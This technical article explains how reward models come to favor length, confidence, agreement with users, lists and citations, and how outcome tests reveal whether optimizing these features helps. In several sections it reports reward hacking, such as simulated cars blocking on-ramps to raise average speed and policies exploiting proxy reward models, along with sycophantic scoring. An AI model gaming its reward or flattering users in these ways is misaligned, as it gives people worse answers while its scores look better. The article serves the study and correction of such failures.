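# Downstream outcomes as the test of whether a rewarded feature reflects quality

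## What does it mean for a rewarded feature to be a bias?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score for quality. Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to raise this score. Many reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer, sound confident, agree with the user or include many citations. Any of these features might make an answer better, or might only raise its score. One way to find out is an outcome test, in which researchers optimize the feature and check whether something they measure without the score, such as the share of correct answers, also improves.

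### From preference judgments to trained behavior

Training a reward model begins with pairs. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Developers gather thousands of such choices and fit the model so that the difference between two scores predicts the annotator's pick. The standard formula goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(q, A) − r(q, B))

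Here q is the prompt, r the score, and σ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that annotators will pick A about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for their reasons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set and found that when only one response had a structured format, such as a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. A model can fit those choices by adding points for lists, whether or not annotators picked the responses because of the lists.

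Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N they sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model itself as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the language model: it produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable. Researchers call the model under training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy is the same model before this training. The usual objective also includes a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another), which charges the policy π for moving away from the reference policy:

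maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constant β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the known solution to this problem, in which each response y to a prompt x gets a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The exponential can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in frequency. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often, but one scores half a point higher purely because it is longer, then with β at 0.1 the optimized policy produces the longer one about 150 times as often as the other.

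An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score responses or to choose between two. Developers use judges to rank models by win rate, and in training to replace human annotators or the reward model. If a feature makes the judge used in training rate responses higher, the policy learns to produce that feature more often, just as it would under a reward model.

### Finding out what moves a score

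Long answers may score higher on average because they contain more facts, not because they are long. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set in which the most negative texts also have the most typos. Comparing average scores on that data would attribute the effect of typos to sentiment, even if the reward model did not respond to sentiment.

To measure a feature's causal effect on the score, researchers edit that feature in many responses, hold the rest fixed, and average the difference in score between the two versions. Another language model usually does the editing, and it changes other things even when told to change only, for example, the sentiment. GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever the instruction. Researchers call a feature that changes unintentionally an off-target feature. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, from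 positive to negative and back to positive, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the effect of spelling on the score cancels. This method assumes that the unintended edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the target feature's effect without interacting with it. Both assumptions are probably less accurate for length, since it is hard to make an answer much longer without adding content.

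Even good reward models have plenty of score-moving features, meaning features that change the score when they change. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, four at or near the top of the field and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. To test the effect of length, they had each model score a wrong answer to a grade-school math problem against a short correct answer and then against a wordier version of it. The short versions averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but picked it at a high rate when it was long. Several newer models erred in the opposite direction and more often ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too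 far.

Hedging lowered scores in every model. When the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average, and among wrong answers all five models favored the blunt version over the hedged one. Results also varied by 2 to 28% with the position of the correct answer. Scores also rose or fell with how typical a text's style was of a particular language model, compared with a panel of others. The average correlation was only about 0.1, though for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

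To test whether a reward model favors agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model already ranked the correct answer first, then added the user's guess to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong guess (ideal 0%) | Agreement with a right guess (ideal 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
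| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The AllenAI model looks nearly perfect in the right-hand column, but it also agreed with most of the wrong guesses, so part of that result comes from a tendency to agree whether or not a guess is right.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and length among the format features that raise scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derives more specific descriptions from 50 scored response pairs, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

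A feature can raise the score without being a bias. For example, adding a missing step to a proof raises the score, and it should. To call a feature a bias, we need a standard for what the score should reflect.

### Stipulation and human preference

The designer of a test can stipulate how answers should be ranked. Fein and colleagues hold that a reward model with some ability at a task should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged correct answer at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer lowest. They also hold that wordiness should not affect the score when correctness stays the same. Such rules are easy to apply and give clear results, but they reflect the designer's opinions. They also require a known answer, which is why most of the tests above use questions that have one. Someone deciding on a medical treatment may prefer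 the hedged correct answer to the direct one if the evidence is weak. For a travel plan or a letter of condolence, it is hard to say what ranking a designer would stipulate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used human preferences to judge whether a rewarded feature is a bias. Using the double rewrite, they made pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models and three AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time. The AI judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

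Reward models favored the list version in 89.5% of pairs but disagreed with people in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. By the standard of human preference, the models' strong tendency to favor lists is barely a bias. But that standard doesn't measure whether the lists helped anyone follow the answer.

### Citations and the limits of preference

The gap is easier to see with citations, because anyone can open the cited page and check whether it supports the claim. Search Arena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed over 12,000 of these votes with an extended Bradley–Terry model, which gives a feature a positive coefficient if answers with more of it tend to win. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for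 length. They then had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and label each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

A reward model that reproduced these votes faithfully would add nearly as many points for an irrelevant citation as for a sound one, yet it would count as unbiased under the human-preference standard. However, Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. Nobody swapped good citations for bad ones in an otherwise identical answer, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have pleased users for some other reason.

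Researchers voted differently in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports a similar analysis of a platform where scientists compare answers grounded in the research literature. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The number of citations was only weakly related to their votes (a coefficient of 0.039). Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant and contradicting citations, which the analysis combines, had one of −0.154.

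*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons with a statistical model that also accounts for length, content that only one of the answers contains, and which language models wrote them. A response whose citations were spread over more sources (by one standard deviation) was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with more citations in total (also by one standard deviation) was 3.5 points less likely. The effects had the same directions in ResearchQA, a smaller data set of 169 comparisons. The original analysis found a small positive coefficient for citation count, not a negative one. A likely reason for the difference is that Hou and colleagues hold the spread of sources fixed, so extra citations are more often repeats of the same paper.

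Four AI judges also evaluated the same pairs. All four favored varied sources more strongly than the scientists had, by 5.2 to 7.5 points on SciArena. The judges differed on citation count. One penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, another by 2.1, and the other two showed no significant effect. None of the judges could open the sources.

These findings can all be true, because members of the public with everyday questions and scientists with access to the cited papers are doing different work. But they are awkward for the human-preference standard, under which an irrelevant citation counts as a flaw or a merit depending on whom the developer asked, even though the relation between the claim and the cited page stays the same.

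Asking experts does not always help, either. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, gathered 26,804 blind choices between medical answers from more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing grade in 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom in preference, received one in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures do not rank the two fairly. The comparison within pairs is more informative. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own ratings of harmlessness and accuracy did. Clarity and completeness can fairly be counted as part of quality, but that does not make preference a good measure of safety.

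### What the response was for

The remaining standard is the effect on outcomes. By that standard, a scorer is biased when it gives a feature more weight than the feature's contribution to the intended outcome justifies. An outcome measure is a measure of how well a response served its purpose, obtained without using the reward model or judge under test.

Lamparth and colleagues explain why preference data alone cannot show whether a rewarded feature is a bias. They call a feature spurious if it adds no information about a response's true worth once the prompt and the response's other features are known. Many different reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not identify the right one. Suppose that in every training pair the longer answer is also the more complete one. A model that scores length and a model that scores completeness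 then predict the same votes, and their scores diverge only when a policy starts to write long answers with little in them.

In real data, the longer answer can almost always be the better one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways of assessing answers of deliberately varied quality. The longer answer was better in 99.3% of its human comparisons, and people chose the better answer 66.9% of the time. Annotators later judged the same pairs with the lengths reversed, but the analysis still could not separate a bias toward length from a response to real quality.

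Most of the disputed features are probably partially informative, meaning that they go with quality only in some cases or up to some amount. Agreement with the user is one example. Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from the internal workings of their reward models, but could not reduce agreement with wrong guesses without other losses, such as less agreement with right ones. Length is another example. In one experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty that shortened answers also made them less accurate on open-ended questions. A feature's value can also change with the material, which is why *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses its corrections to a reward model separately for each data set. A yes-or-no answer to whether such a feature is a bias will often be wrong in some cases, so it is more useful to find out up to what amount, and on what kinds of prompt, more of the feature helps.

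The outcomes fall into three kinds. Verified correctness means, for example, that the answer to a math problem matches the known solution or that a program passes its tests. Task success is what a person or system gets done with the response, such as repairing a fault or filing the right form. Comprehension is what a reader understands afterwards, which researchers can check by asking questions about the material. A feature can do well on one of these and badly on another. A dense technical answer may be correct but confuse its reader, and a hedge doesn't make an answer more correct but may keep someone from acting on a wrong one. The outcome standard therefore still requires someone to stipulate what the response is for, though that is usually easier to agree on than how long it should be or how confident it should sound.

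## How does the outcome test work?

Suppose a reward model gives extra points for bulleted lists, and a developer wants to know whether lists help people follow an explanation. The developer makes the policy write more lists, has people read the new answers, and checks whether these readers understand more than readers of the original answers do.

### The steps

The developer first defines the feature and the intended outcome precisely enough to measure both. The feature might be the share of lines that begin with a bullet, and the outcome might be the share of comprehension questions that readers answer correctly. This is best done before any results come in, because someone who tries many outcome measures will probably find one that improves by chance.

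The next step is to fix a reference policy, whose responses provide the baseline. The result may hold only for that policy, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two reference policies from different model lineages.

The developer then changes how much of the feature the responses contain. The mildest way is to have another language model rewrite the reference policy's responses as lists. Rewriting can leave most of the content unchanged, but it doesn't show what a policy would do to get a higher reward. A policy in training may use lists in ways that no rewriter would, such as breaking an argument into fragments. Best-of-N sampling goes further by selecting the response that the reward model scores highest out of N, but it can't make any response more than N times as frequent as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can lead the policy to responses that the reference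 policy almost never produced.

Optimizing the whole score increases every feature the reward model favors, not only lists. To isolate the effect of lists, the developer can train one policy on the original score and another on the score without the points for lists, then compare the two policies.

Now the developer measures the outcome. Let R(x, y) be the outcome of response y to prompt x, such as the share of questions a reader then gets right. The average outcome of a policy π is

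J(π, R) = E[R(x, y)]

where x comes from a fixed distribution of prompts and y from the policy. The outcome change is

ΔJ = J(π_new, R) − J(π_ref, R)

If readers answer 62% of the questions correctly with the reference policy's responses and 66% with the new policy's, ΔJ is 4 percentage points. Another reward model fitted to the same votes is a poor source for R because it may give lists higher scores for the same reason.

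The developer repeats the comparison at several strengths by raising N, lowering β or changing the number of points for each list. A few lists may help readers while many confuse them, and a test at one strength would find only one of these effects.

At every strength, the developer also records off-target features. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user. If φ_j(x, y) is the amount of feature j in a response, its change is

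Δ_j = E_new[φ_j] − E_ref[φ_j]

If the answers with more lists are also much shorter, readers may have benefited from the brevity.

### Reading the result

| As optimization gets stronger, the score rises and the outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| rises | The change helps over the tested range, or something that changed along with it does |
| stays flat | The scorer gives points for something that adds nothing to this outcome |
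| falls | The scorer gives points for something that harms this outcome |
| rises, then falls | The feature is probably partially informative, and helps only up to the turning point |

If the score doesn't rise, the optimization failed, and the outcome isn't evidence of what the scorer rewards. A rise in the outcome doesn't show what caused it, so researchers add control runs.

Measured changes are almost never exactly zero, so the test needs a rule for which changes count as zero. Lamparth and colleagues count a change as zero if it is smaller than a chosen multiple of its standard error. The multiple is about 2 for the usual 95% confidence. With a small sample, this threshold can be so large that a real benefit or harm counts as zero. The same rule applies to each off-target feature, and tracking many features produces false alarms. With ten features that don't really change, and independent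 errors, the chance that at least one appears to change is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider missing a real change worse.

### The same score, two policies

An outcome test takes far more resources than running a reward model over an audit set, so developers often rely on the audit set alone. If high scores correlate with good outcomes in that set, they expect a policy with higher scores to have better outcomes too, but this expectation can be wrong.

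Suppose that each response has an amount of content c and an amount of padding p, both measured relative to an average of zero. Content helps the reader, padding does half as much harm, and the reward model gives points for both:

outcome R = c − 0.5p

score S = c + p

In the audit set, c and p are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The score then has variance 1 + 1 = 2, the outcome has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their correlation is

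0.5 / √(2 × 1.25) ≈ 0.32

which is modest but positive.

Now a developer optimizes a policy for this score with a KL penalty. This multiplies each response's probability by exp(S/β), up to a constant. Since the score is a sum and the two features are independent, we can work out the effect on each feature separately. If content has variance v under the reference policy, its new density is proportional to

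exp(−c²/2v) · exp(c/β) = exp(−(c − v/β)²/2v) · constant

This is a Gaussian with the same variance as before, but its mean has moved from 0 to v/β. The mean of padding moves in the same way, so the outcome change is

ΔJ = (variance of content)/β − 0.5 × (variance of padding)/β

If the reference policy's responses vary as much as those in the audit set, ΔJ is 1/β − 0.5/β = +0.5/β. For another policy whose responses have roughly the same content (a variance of 0.1) but differ in padding as much as before, ΔJ is 0.1/β − 0.5/β = −0.4/β. Optimization therefore helps the first policy's readers and harms the second's, even though the score rises for both, by 2/β and 1.1/β, and the audit set is the same.

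Optimization works on differences among the responses a policy already produces. If the responses differ mainly in padding, picking the high scorers mainly adds padding. The same pattern appears in best-of-N, where choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the expected outcome by about 0.62 for the policy with varied content and lowers it by 0.67 for the policy that varies mainly in padding.

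The developer could have noticed the problem by calculating the correlation on responses from the policy with uniform content, where it is −0.64. More generally, for a single prompt, the covariance between score and outcome across the reference policy's responses shows whether gentle optimization will at first raise or lower the outcome, but not how long that trend will last.

### When a good proxy fails

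Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of a base policy, which plays the role of the reference policy here. A score S is a correlated proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy ends up with

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Requiring a positive correlation excludes scores that were never reasonable. A policy trained on the negative of the true reward would do badly, but not by exploiting a flaw in a good proxy. The same goes for the policy with uniform content, since the score and the outcome already disagree across its own responses. The outcome must also fall below the base policy's, so if it rises and then falls but stays above that starting point, the result isn't reward hacking under this definition, although stopping earlier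 would have been better.

Even a very high correlation doesn't prevent reward hacking. Suppose that a feature f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, and that the score is simply f. A moderate amount of f helps and a large amount hurts, so that the outcome is f − 0.25f². The correlation between score and outcome under the base policy is 0.94. A KL-penalized policy has a mean of 1/β for f, which gives

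ΔJ = 1/β − 0.25/β²

At β = 1, the outcome improves by 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 when β = 0.5, falls to zero at β = 0.25, and becomes a loss below that. A developer who tested only β = 1 would not find a problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars receive a reward for the average speed of all traffic, while the true goal is short commutes. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic speed up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

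Another setting used language models, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimization without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while optimization with the best KL penalty tested raised it to 16.81. However, the larger reward model isn't an outcome measure in the sense used here, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimization.

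They also proved a lower bound on the outcome change:

ΔJ/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ΔS/σ_S − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

ΔS is the increase in the average score, and σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of true reward and score under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, averaging this ratio over the new policy's responses, and subtracting 1. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved, even if nobody has measured it for the new policy.

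This guarantee holds only for weak optimization. For the policy with varied content, the bound is positive only while β is above about 3.1, although the outcome improves at every β. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train policies against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Their bound is tighter, but in this example it reaches zero at the same β. With stronger optimization, the developer has to measure the outcome.

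### Removed, relocated or overcorrected

Developers who find a bias often try to correct it, for example by subtracting points for length. To find out whether a correction worked, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy π optimized for the original score with a policy π′ optimized for the corrected one. In their analysis, ΔJ is J(π′, R) − J(π, R), so the baseline is the policy trained on the uncorrected score, not the reference policy. They classify the result by the outcome change and by whether any other spurious feature changes:

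| Outcome change | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| ΔJ > 0 | Bias removed | Improvement, but with a new bias |
| ΔJ = 0 | No effect | Bias relocated, without harm |
| ΔJ < 0 | Overcorrection | Bias relocated, with harm |

Their main theorem concerns what an audit set can show about this. Let B be any statistic that depends only on the original score, the corrected score, the true reward and the features of the responses in the audit set. Ranking accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score, is one such statistic. The correlation between score and true reward is another. For any fixed β, there are cases with four different reference policies, but the same audit set, scores and true reward, in which

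B₁ = B₂ = B₃ = B₄

for every such statistic B. Yet the correction removes the bias for one policy, brings improvement with a new bias for another, relocates the bias for the third and overcorrects for the fourth. Since B may use the true reward, even perfect outcome measurements for every response in the audit set would not distinguish the four cases.

The proof uses Gaussian features, much like the example with content and padding. Suppose the score is aφ₁ + bφ₂ + wφ₃, where φ₁ is length, φ₂ is confidence and φ₃ is accuracy. Only accuracy matters for the outcome, so R = wφ₃, and the correction removes the term aφ₁. When features are correlated, giving points for one of them also moves the means of the others, in proportion to their covariance with it. Removing the points for length therefore has the effects

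Δ₂ = −ρa/β and ΔJ = −σaw/β

where ρ is the covariance of length with confidence under the reference policy, and σ is its covariance with accuracy. Let a and w be positive. If the reference policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, ρ is negative and the correction makes the policy more confident. If its longer answers tend to be more accurate, σ is positive and accuracy falls. Different signs of ρ and σ give the different results in the table, and an audit set made from other models' responses need not have the same covariances. In the training run by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty did raise expressed confidence.

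The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also relies on changing the reference policy while the audit set stays the same, so it doesn't rule out using an audit set sampled from the policy the developer plans to optimize. With several responses per prompt and a measured outcome for each, a developer could in principle predict the result of optimization by weighting every response by exp(S/β). Under strong optimization, however, a few rare responses carry almost all the weight, and a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them.

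Ranking accuracy also does not measure the scale of the scores, which matters even when the reference policy is fixed. Doubling every score changes no ranking but has the same effect on the optimized policy as halving β. In the example where the outcome is f − 0.25f², doubling the scores at β = 0.5 would turn a gain of 1 into no gain. Corrections often change the scale of the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale before and after.

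A companion theorem shows that researchers can tell the cases apart if they also have the responses of π and π′, with the true reward and all the listed spurious features measured on them. The signs of ΔJ and Δ_j then give the correct cell of the table. This result is less surprising than the theorem that audit sets are insufficient, because those quantities define the table and the result follows almost directly from the definitions.

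The framework assumes that both policies are exact solutions of the KL-penalized problem for a single exchange with the user, which real training only approximates. Scores, true rewards and features must be bounded over the reference policy's responses, and no feature may be a linear combination of the others in the audit set. Almost every response must also have a counterpart that differs in one feature and matches it in the rest. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this last assumption is fragile, since a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks.

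The hardest requirement to meet in practice is a complete list of spurious features. A correction may shift the policy toward a feature that nobody tracked, so a test can rule out substitution only among the measured features. The method also compares only averages, so it could miss a change in which half the answers became more confident and half became less so.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify that it had removed a bias. In five of the papers, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from re-evaluations by Lamparth and colleagues. Twelve others tested the optimized policy and reported a better outcome, but lacked the off-target measurements needed to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure how a policy's outcome changed. No paper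 measured how confident the optimized policy sounded, even though a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging. Many of the corrections may have worked, but the published results are not enough to determine which ones did.

### Benchmark accuracy and trained policies

How much this matters in practice depends on how well audit scores predict the performance of real policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that cover factuality, math, safety and other skills. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling from a single policy, on seven tests that included math problems and programming tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

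That is a strong relationship, so an audit set can be a useful guide. But all 113 reward models selected from the same 16 responses to each prompt, so the experiment didn't vary the reference policy, and changing that policy is what changes the result in the theorem and in the example with content and padding. The collection also included some weak reward models, and it is easier to predict the difference between a bad model and a good one than between two good ones. One of the seven tests relies on an AI judge, so its result isn't strictly an outcome measure.

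The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The benchmark roughly identified the weak reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped considerably when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from the policy's. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model within their own setup instead of using the finished model.

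Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation. They analyze how a response's logit, the number that determines its probability, changes during training. In the simplest case, it changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's current average score. A response that scores below average becomes less likely, so it often makes no difference exactly how far below average its score is. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect, because π(y) is close to zero.

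Some reward errors help training, even though they count as mistakes in ranking accuracy. If a mediocre response is common and the best one is rare, training can raise the probability of the mediocre response first and then stall. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had −1. With correct scores, the policy moved to the mediocre response and stayed there for a long time. When the mediocre response wrongly received −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

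Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy. It forgives a wrong ranking if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make them more common. In symbols, a comparison counts as correct if

max r(x, y⁻) < max{r(x, y⁺), V(x)}

where y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ stands for the worse ones, and V(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure depends on the policy, so the same reward model can do well for one policy and badly for another.

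Shang and colleagues tested the harm-aware version of accuracy by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and some correlations in the experiment were negative. These figures are imprecise, since a rank correlation across only 13 reward models has a standard error of almost 0.3. The true reward came from another reward model, although Shang and colleagues report similar trends when an AI judge compared the policies instead.

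Their experiment on following instructions used an outcome that a program can check. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and a response was correct only if it met both. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, half points could lead it to learn only that constraint, while the stricter reward let it learn both. In some other cases, half points worked better. Both rewards score a correct response above an incorrect one, so each would have a ranking accuracy of 100%.

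## Does making answers longer or shorter change how often they are correct?

Length is the most studied feature that affects an answer's score, and researchers can optimize for longer or shorter answers. They usually measure length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A hundred tokens are roughly 75 English words.

Length can affect correctness in two ways. A longer answer can make more claims, each of which may be right or wrong. Longer written reasoning also gives a model more computation before its final answer, because the model computes each step from the text it has already produced. Repeating what an answer already contains doesn't make it more or less correct. Experiments on ordinary answers and on written reasoning have had quite different results.

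### Longer answers and simulated preference

Early experiments suggested that much of the apparent benefit of training on a reward model came from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human ratings of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and automatically generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

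To find out how much of the gain in score came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so 2% of the gain remained among answers of similar length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. But on WebGPT and Stack, the new answers were so much longer that few buckets contained both old and new ones. They therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which held the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. The shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

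They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

This reward is highest for an answer of exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Another method, included for comparison, was to take eight answers from the untrained model and keep the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the untrained model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

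| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The length-only reward achieved about the same win rates as reward models trained on thousands of preferences, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The win rates come from 12 simulated annotators, all prompted OpenAI models, which chose between two answers to each of 500 prompts. Singhal and colleagues warn that this measure may itself favor longer answers. If it does, a policy trained on length would win without giving better answers.

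The simulated annotators can't have been judging by length alone, though. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training on length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but stayed at 58% on Stack.

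Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, then trained a new reward model on the rest. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before any training, and beat the ordinary policy, which averaged 257, in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the same procedure produced a policy that won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance.

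There is some evidence that longer answers can be both more complete and less correct. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained a policy on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. Its answers grew longer. Judges who did not use the rubrics rated the new answers about one point higher than the old ones for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness. This was a single training run, and a judge's rating of correctness is weaker evidence than a check against known answers.

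### What a length penalty did to accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues did check against known answers when they tested the opposite direction. Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strong models in the tests by Fein and colleagues. They trained the policy on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, and subtracted a penalty from each score:

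reward = score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They used three penalty strengths, with λ at 0, 4 and 8, and trained four policies at each strength from different random seeds.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
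| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options. The policy answered 1,000 questions and stated a probability that each answer was right, and an AI judge compared the answers with the known ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, on which the policy had to pick a letter. The last row is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

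With the strongest penalty, the policy became less accurate and more confident. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and most of the increase (0.15 of 0.19) came from lower accuracy. Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. At λ = 4, the changes were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

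The size of the drop is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without the penalty. Sampling 1,000 questions adds an error of only about ±0.03, so most of the width of the λ = 8 interval must come from differences between the four training runs, some of which probably lost far more accuracy than others.

The experiment doesn't show that shorter answers are less accurate. The lengths in the table come from answers to 50 UltraFeedback prompts, not from the TriviaQA answers, which are typically a name or a short phrase. Nobody measured whether the TriviaQA answers became shorter. Length also doesn't explain the drop in accuracy well, because the λ = 8 policy wrote only 11% less than the original model but lost more than a quarter of its accuracy.

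The experiment shows that training against length can damage a policy on questions where length hardly matters. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty removed hedging, but that would explain the higher confidence better than the wrong answers. The policy's MMLU score held steady, which suggests it still had much of its knowledge. It may have refused to answer more often, which the grading would count as an error. Lamparth and colleagues consider this unlikely, but they did not measure refusals.

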